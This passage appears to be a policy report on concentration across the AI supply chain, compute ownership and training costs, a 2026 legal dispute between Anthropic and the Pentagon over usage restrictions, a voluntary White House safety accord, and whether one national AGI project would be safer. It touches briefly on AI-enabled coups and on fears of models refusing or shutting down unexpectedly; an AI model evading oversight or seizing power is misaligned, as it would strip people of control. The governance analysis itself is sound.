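The scale is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in this example. The American authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

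Akimitsu took market shares from official statistics, industry analysts and, for models, the OpenRouter marketplace. Where sources report small producers only as a group, Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so the concentration scores are minimums.

| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
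| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

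Akimitsu gives only the leading company's share of finished AI chips, 86 per cent, but that alone puts the index at about 7,400 at least. Electricity has no score because the problem is a queue for grid connections rather than a dominant seller. Power plants with a combined capacity of about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid.

The table measures concentration among companies for models, cloud services and chips, but among countries for minerals. China's 93 per cent of graphite processing may be split among many competing companies, but a Chinese export ban would stop all of them from exporting. When Akimitsu measures AI developers by country, their concentration index is about 5,500, close to that of cobalt mining, because nearly all the leading models come from the United States and China. It was about 3,000 in 2023. Whether models count as concentrated therefore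 depends on whether the concern is control by a company or by a government. The rise in concentration from models to packaging and chip-making machines is more reliable, since those figures all compare companies.

The score for models is also among the least certain, since OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of the use on OpenRouter. But Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (January 2026) cites research in which closed models had about 80 per cent of use and 96 per cent of revenue. The market may have changed in between. Revenue also differs from use, because a cheap model can be heavily used and earn little.

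### What the index misses

The index treats companies as independent even when they have the same owner. If one investor controlled the companies with 30 and 20 per cent in the example above, the market would have two equal competitors and an index of 5,000, not 3,800. Partial ownership is harder to adjust for. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and Google competes with it, yet a standard calculation counts the two competitors, Google and Anthropic, as independent.

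Measuring each layer separately also hides how one layer depends on another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, also rents compute to Anthropic. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the big cloud companies are best placed to profit from AI because developers need more and more of their computing power.

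This dependence is mutual when the developer is large, because a cloud company that cut it off would lose one of its best customers. The dependence is probably more dangerous for a small developer, whose revenue matters little to the cloud company.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It bases the estimate on chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports, and converts different chips into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

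Ownership is more concentrated than use. Measured in the same unit, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.6 million. These are middle estimates, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Perhaps 16 million were in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI, so the five developers together used less than 40 per cent. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran products such as Meta's advertising and Google's search. The large owners could therefore move some of their computing power to their own AI laboratories if they thought it worthwhile, an option that a developer that rents does not have.

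Some AI developers want to own more of the supply chain. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale filing includes plans for data centres of its own and for compute spending of as much as $567 billion. This would make it less dependent on Amazon and Google, but not on TSMC or the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory.

### What training an advanced model costs

Estimates of training costs vary widely because some count only the final run, which produces the finished model, while others include earlier experiments. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive final run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly a doubling each year, slower than Epoch AI's own reported trend of 3.5-fold annual growth.

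Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for models it released. The rest went to testing ideas, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

A follower can skip some of this work because it can see what succeeded. Denain and Wu compare OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, using roughly a year of spending from the two companies' stock-market filings. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs took about 23 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 10 per cent at OpenAI. If followers save mainly on experiments, final runs should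 take a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai hardly does, so the evidence that followers save mainly on experiments is weak. Still, both companies produced competitive models for a small fraction of OpenAI's budget.

Being second is therefore much cheaper than being first, but staying near the front is getting harder to afford. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. This includes the cost of serving customers, which a developer must also pay if it wants to compete for them.

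### How far open-weight models lag behind

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated a three-month lag in October 2025, so the lag seems to have grown slightly, though one month is a small change in a measure like this.

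Researchers calculate the lag by finding when a closed model first scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. In a June 2026 comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. It scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, a level the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, another closed model, had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago closed models were at GLM's level, and nobody could yet know how long open-weight models would take to reach Fable's. If closed models start improving faster, a four-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

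The lag depends on the task. In autumn 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity and about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Public tests also leave out any stronger models that developers keep for their own use. The lag may not matter to someone who wants to summarise documents, but even six months is more of a concern for a company defending its network against attackers who use the newest closed model.

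Even a perfect copy of the best model would need hardware to run on. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, a single copy takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 of them, or 18 if each parameter is stored in half a byte. A company with millions of users needs many copies, and it will probably rent the chips from a large cloud company or buy them from Nvidia. Memory from the same three suppliers now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components.

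Smaller models reduce this dependence. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million AI agents running at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones. People who don't need the best model therefore have a real alternative, and some can run a small model on a laptop. But anyone serving a leading open-weight model to a whole country mostly replaces dependence on a developer with dependence on whoever owns the chips.

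### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman, for whom the index is partly named, explained in 1945 how a country can turn trade into political power. Both sides gain from trade, so either can threaten to stop it. The threat is strongest when the other side would lose much more and could not easily find a new partner. Suppose, for illustration, that trade between two countries makes up 2 per cent of the large country's total trade and 40 per cent of the small one's. Ending it would harm the small country far more. The large country may never have to carry out the threat, because the small one will adjust its policies to avoid it. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which had deliberately made itself the most important customer of several countries in south-eastern Europe.

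China's controls on gallium are a recent case. The world produces only about 900 tonnes of the metal a year, so China loses little income by withholding it, while foreign manufacturers have almost no other suppliers. The price outside China rose sharply after China required export licences and then banned sales to American buyers. In November 2025 China suspended the ban for about a year as part of a trade truce with the United States, which suggests that it valued the ban partly as a bargaining tool.

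Losing access to gallium was a greater threat than paying more for it, because a factory that needs gallium and cannot get any makes no chips. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price affects the cost of a product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise that cost by 0.1 per cent.

Using this leverage also gives other countries a reason to escape it. Since 2023, companies have announced projects to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. The same probably applies to American restrictions on chips, which have strengthened Beijing's case for building its own.

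### Where industrial policy can reduce concentration

Gallium, the most concentrated mineral on the list, is also one of the easier problems to solve. It is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production. Solving the problem therefore requires extra equipment at existing plants but no new mines.

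Akimitsu finds a similar pattern for other minerals by comparing countries' reserves with what they refine. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves and processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite. It has about 1 per cent of cobalt reserves and refines 79 per cent of cobalt. For every mineral with reported reserves, the concentration index is higher for mining than for reserves, and higher still for refining where figures exist. Akimitsu concludes that countries built this concentration and that industrial policy can change it.

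Private companies have not done so because a new refinery is a risky investment. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, and an established Chinese producer could undercut a newcomer again. Chinese refiners have also had two decades to learn to cut their costs. Akimitsu recommends that governments guarantee a minimum price or promise to buy the output, so that lenders will finance a plant despite the threat of a price war. Some evidence suggests that temporary support can work. South Korea's drive to build heavy industry in the 1970s raised output in the targeted industries, and the gains lasted for decades after the subsidies ended.

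Policy can do more about some materials than others. Governments can do most about gallium and silicon, which are not scarce. Diversifying the supply of graphite would require expensive new refineries, and switching to synthetic graphite would not help, because China makes more than 90 per cent of the type used in batteries. Rare earths and tungsten are the hardest cases in the short run. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong as the best ones, and new mines and refineries take years to build, so Akimitsu suggests stockpiling in the meantime. Cobalt ore is concentrated in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but more than half of new electric-car batteries already contain no cobalt.

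This plan is convincing for minerals, but it leaves out the companies with the highest scores. Spare alumina refineries can produce gallium, but no spare factory can make ASML's machines or quickly take over TSMC's packaging. Governments could subsidise competitors, and several are trying to attract chip factories, but competitors would need decades of specialised knowledge as well as money. Akimitsu argues that people built the concentration, which is also true of ASML, but that does not make it easy to undo.

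### What a fall in AI investment would do

A loss of investor confidence in AI could change the market much faster than industrial policy could. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those in the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After a financial panic in 1893 bankrupted many American railways, J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined lines into a few large systems.

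Other writers expect a crash to help newcomers, as one did in telecommunications. Companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and after investors lost their money, others could use the network cheaply. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could similarly buy AI assets at low prices. The economist DeLong expects leftover chip clusters to be useful for analysing large amounts of data.

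Chips lose their value faster than cable. At Epoch AI's earlier figure of 49 per cent improvement a year for the same money, a new chip does about 3.3 times as much per dollar after three years. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continued until sales stopped, about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold would be less than a year old at that point. New entrants would have a few years to make good use of it, provided they could get it cheaply.

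Five companies own 71 per cent of AI compute, and most of them have other profitable businesses, so they may not have to sell their chips cheaply in a crash. Developers that rent compute would be in more danger, especially if they had committed to pay for more than their customers wanted. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also doubts that a crash would spread the benefits as earlier ones did, because today's infrastructure owners are better able to extract money from the developers who depend on them. It accepts that open-weight models could remain useful after this boom, as cable did after the last one.

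Wheeler's forecast seems more likely for developers and cloud companies, but the big companies' capacity to buy rivals is limited. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five owners' investment would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Both forecasts could also come true, with start-ups renting cheap chips from a cloud company that has bought its largest rival. There was little sign of a glut in mid-2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold.

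### Competition law, public compute and public models

Competition law is the obvious defence against the takeovers that Wheeler fears. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma wants the authorities to act before any crash. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that cases brought after the harm cannot keep up with technology markets. Wheeler also wants rules that keep data, compute and models open to competitors on fair terms, an idea from internet regulation that he put to the European Parliament in January.

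Competition authorities can sometimes stop a dominant company from buying a foreign supplier. Akimitsu is therefore slightly too pessimistic in thinking that competition law can reach cloud services and models but not the layers above them in the supply chain, which are mostly in foreign or state hands. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs much of the industry uses, for $40 billion. It gave up in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal and regulators in Europe also objected. But authorities cannot create a second ASML, and blocking the merger did not prevent Nvidia from dominating the market for AI chips.

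Governments can intervene in the data centre and cloud layer by funding public compute. Germany and the European Union paid about €500 million for JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened at Jülich in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Scientists can use it without going through Microsoft or Google. But OpenAI was using about 70 times as much computing power at the end of that year, and every week Anthropic now spends more than JUPITER cost. The EU's planned gigafactories would be much larger, though their whole €20 billion fund is less than the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build a single one-gigawatt data centre. At this scale, public money can make researchers independent of cloud companies, but it gives little influence over the market. Most of it also goes to Nvidia and its suppliers, which adds to demand in the most concentrated layers.

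Publicly built models add to the part of the AI supply chain that is already the most competitive. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and published how they had trained it. Apertus has one-fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3 and is no substitute for the most advanced models, but anyone can inspect and keep it, and no company can change its terms.

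A government can afford a more ambitious public model if it accepts being some months behind the leading developers. Most rich countries could afford the $141 million MiniMax spent on a year of research compute, even with salaries and data added. Few could easily have matched OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, and the leading developers have raised their spending a great deal since. A government might do better to adapt an existing open-weight model to its own languages and public services and spend most of the money on running it, since that is what its citizens would notice.

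## Whether governments can, and should, take direct control of advanced AI

A government that does not train its own advanced AI can still try to overrule a company that does. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic allow any lawful use of its model, Claude. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and declared the company a security risk, but Anthropic has kept both exceptions.

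### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always included the two exceptions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two exceptions.

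Anthropic objected to surveillance because it thought the law was out of date. American agencies, for example, have bought location records that data brokers collect from phones. Analysts could never study such records for the whole population, but an AI system might. Anthropic objected to weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could remove the objection to weapons, but the objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed.

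The department's demand applied to all its AI suppliers, not just Anthropic. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". He and other officials argued that the military's civilian leaders, rather than a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, a commander might have needed a company's permission during an operation.

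Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the supplier of an essential system should not control lawful military uses of it. His argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

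The argument also depends on the law already setting the right limits. Congress could ban or authorise the uses Anthropic objected to. Until it does, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the executive branch to apply old laws to new technology, often in secret, while Anthropic's exceptions let a private company set limits that no voter approved.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

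Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. A day later Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

The department's written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic could enforce its military terms only by contract. Once the department had installed a model, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down.

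Government lawyers later dropped most of this claim and relied on a lack of trust. At a hearing in May, one of them spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The worry was that Anthropic could train future versions of Claude to refuse more. This is more reasonable than the fear of a remote switch, because the department would need new versions to keep up with its adversaries. But the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, and Michael's memo did not explain why those tests would miss such a change.

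### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, section 3252 of the military procurement code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 designation and the wider bans | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
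| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
| Effect | The government may not enforce these measures | The department may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them |
| Undecided | Whether higher courts will uphold the judgment | Whether the full appeals court will rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin issued the March injunction in San Francisco, and the government appealed a week later, according to the Associated Press's *Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute* (2026).

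In April the Washington judges declined to suspend the other designation, without deciding whether it was lawful. According to the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they compared the harm to each side. Anthropic stood to lose money, while a suspension would have forced the military to keep using an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges also cited signs that the refusal had won Anthropic customers. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude's app had reached second place in the App Store.

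Lin's August judgment went further than her injunction. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticism, and had done so without first giving it a chance to respond. She also ruled that section 3252 covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that it did not let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government was meanwhile discussing how to use Claude Mythos, then in restricted release, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

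Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier. Outlook Business reported that the department was already removing Anthropic's products and planned to finish by 30 September.

On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This was consistent with Lin's ruling, which covered only the section 3252 designation. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

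Three weeks later the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever that person's motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, so in his view the company fits the definition even if its intentions are noble. He accepted that the department might reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", refer to deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

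The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, a narrower provision than the 2018 law. The judges disagreed more about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Katsas's reading could apply to almost any AI supplier. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the department's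 demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the request and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

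Competition among developers made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Claude, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because most of its customers were elsewhere, though it told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The dispute shows that the US government can drop an AI developer and do it serious damage, but not that the government can force a developer to supply what it doesn't want to supply.

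### Legal powers to compel or stop a developer

| Power | What it lets the US government do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set contract terms, end contracts and exclude a supplier | The company can give up government business |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | It may not cover changes to the product |
| Export controls | Forbid foreign sales or foreign use | They do not stop training or use at home |
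| Seizure | Take over a company's property | It needs authority from Congress, and compensation |
| A new law | Require licences or inspections, or let officials halt training | Congress has to pass it, and companies can challenge it in court |

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. The strength of his legal case would have depended on what "Claude without restrictions" means. If he wanted the existing model without the two contract terms, he could have argued that he was ordering a product Anthropic already made. His case would have been weaker if he wanted Anthropic to train a version that refused less, because that would have been a new product. He would also have needed cooperation from engineers who objected to the work and could resign.

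The Defense Production Act can also help the US government find out what AI developers are doing. In 2023, President Biden used it to issue an order requiring companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump cancelled the order in 2025.

Export controls are the closest governments have come to stopping a model. When the Commerce Department temporarily banned foreign use of some of Anthropic's models, the company lost customers abroad but could keep operating in the United States.

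A president who seized a data centre without authority from Congress would face a Supreme Court precedent against it. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress, and he had to return the mills. Congress could grant such authority for AI, but it has not passed any law that lets an official halt a training run because the model might be dangerous.

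Presidents can also press companies informally through permits, contracts and export licences, as Trump did when his administration took a share of Nvidia's sales in China. This is faster than legislation but works only on companies that want something from the government.

Officials also need staff who can judge what a model is doing. Only three of the Pentagon's ten authorised posts for responsible AI were filled in February 2026, according to a report by Congress's audit office that Bot Mutiny cites. The department demanded full discretion over how it used Claude that same month.

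### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president, who had banned its products. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At its launch, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

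The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

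According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the accord is voluntary and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies hire these auditors themselves, as they do their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for financial auditors and punishes those who ignore them. An AI auditor who finds a dangerous model can tell the company, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop its release.

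Refusing to sign carries no formal penalty either. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large share of the world's AI compute, are not among the six. But a company that depends on federal contracts or export licences may not feel entirely free to refuse. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the company. Fear of officials like him might make the companies keep their promises, but it could equally make them give way on matters unrelated to safety.

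The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would be a considerable improvement if the law specified what auditors must check, who sees the results and what happens when a model fails. A law that only required companies to hire an auditor would add much less.

### One state-led project or several private ones

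The accord leaves each company in charge of its own models. Some people instead want the government to replace the competing companies with one national project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because start-ups could not handle superintelligence safely. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

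Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered whether the West should have only one AGI project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They assumed that the US government would be heavily involved in any such project. They found its effects on security and on the race with China unclear, but thought it would concentrate power, and on balance they opposed it.

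A single project would end the race among American companies. If it combined their chips and researchers, it might also increase the American lead over China and use some of that lead to spend more time on safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing is hardest to avoid when two states are nearly level, so a larger lead could make a race easier to avoid.

China's government might react to an openly national American AI project by speeding up its own work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Beijing already treats AI as a national contest, as supporters of such a project can point out, but Chinese leaders might race harder if they saw the project as a threat to their survival.

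The security argument for merging AI companies into a single project is that spies would have fewer targets. Suppose that five companies have equally good models and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its model to a spy in a given year (the numbers are invented). If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single project with the same defences. But if the government helped each company cut its risk to 5 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 23 per cent, almost as low as for the single project. A government can therefore get much of the benefit by improving the companies' security without merging them. A single project would also attract more determined spies.

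The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. Despite its remote site, military guards and strict censorship, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

A state project would be accountable to the public only if the law gave people outside the executive branch the right to inspect it and the power to stop it. Voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI, and Congress can hold hearings and refuse funding. These powers favour a state project, but they are harder to use when the project is secret, as governments' most important military projects usually are. Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice-president for nearly three months.

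The most serious objection is that a single project would have no rival to check it. Competing developers can find each other's mistakes. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Researchers in one project might all rely on the same faulty method. Anyone planning the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe would also have only one project to control, and nobody else would have comparable AI with which to resist.

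The Pentagon dispute illustrates this loss of checks. Anthropic could refuse, explain its reasons in public and sue. A scientist inside a single government project who had the same objections to surveillance could have written a memo or resigned, and the public might never have heard about it.

Supporters of a single project can reasonably reply that if any one of five projects could cause a catastrophe, the world's safety depends on the most careless of them, and rivals who spot the danger may not be able to stop it. Having several projects protects people better against the abuse of power than against an irreversible accident. Someone who thinks such an accident is close, and that a single project would be more careful, has reason to accept more concentrated control.

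A government with the power to license and inspect several developers would get some of the same benefit while leaving rivals in place. That seems a better first step, particularly for a government that has just lost a case about punishing a critic. Hadshar and Davidson similarly recommend measures that would help whether there is one project or several, such as better security and stronger checks on those in charge.

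An allied project might reduce some of these dangers. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and William MacAskill take as their model Intelsat, which the United States and a group of mostly allied countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States had the best technology and began with about 61 per cent of the ownership, a share that fell as more countries joined. The partners got access to a worldwide network that few could have built alone.

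The Intelsat model appeals to Washington because the United States would keep the leading role, and to its partners because they would get a share and a vote. How much influence that vote would give them depends on the voting rules. Suppose the United States has 52 per cent of the votes in an AI partnership and major decisions need 60 per cent. It could block any major proposal, but could pass one only with the support of partners holding at least another 8 per cent. If major decisions needed only a simple majority, Washington could pass or block any of them alone.

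Even good voting rules might fail if all the chips were in Texas. A president who ignored a vote could keep running the system, and the allies could do little except protest. Partners would have more control in practice if some of the data centres were on their territory, or if the system could not run without their consent. They could also use their control over chip-making machines and memory as leverage. An alliance would not remove the danger of racing with China, and might increase it by isolating China further.

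### "Pacing the Frontier" and "Open Weights"

The employees who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for a brake on automated AI development that governments could use later, a less drastic step than taking over the employees' companies. Someone could sign without thinking that governments should use the brake now.

Another open letter of 2026, "Open Weights", supported models that anyone can download. This seems to conflict with the call for a brake, because a brake requires someone to be in control, and publishing a model's weights gives control away.

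For most models, an agreement on pace would not really conflict with open release. It would mainly limit the training of new models and the large-scale use of AI to improve AI. A developer that obeyed those limits could still publish the model it had trained, and people could keep the open-weight models they already have. Because the best open-weight models trail closed ones, governments could also allow open releases up to a level of ability they had already found to be safe.

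Supporters of open weights still have reason to worry about how officials would use the power to restrict releases. A company that sells closed models would benefit from a rule that slowed its open competitors, and the largest companies would probably help write it. Applying the same limits to open and closed developers would help prevent this, as would requiring governments to publish their evidence before restricting a release.

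The main conflict is over a model that can do AI research by itself. If its developer published the weights, any group with enough chips could continue the research outside the agreement, and nobody could recall the model. Inspectors might still catch the group if the work needed a large data centre. But if the computing needed keeps falling about tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, research that takes 10,000 chips today would take 100 in two years, which would be much easier to hide.

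## Whether public ownership would give the public control

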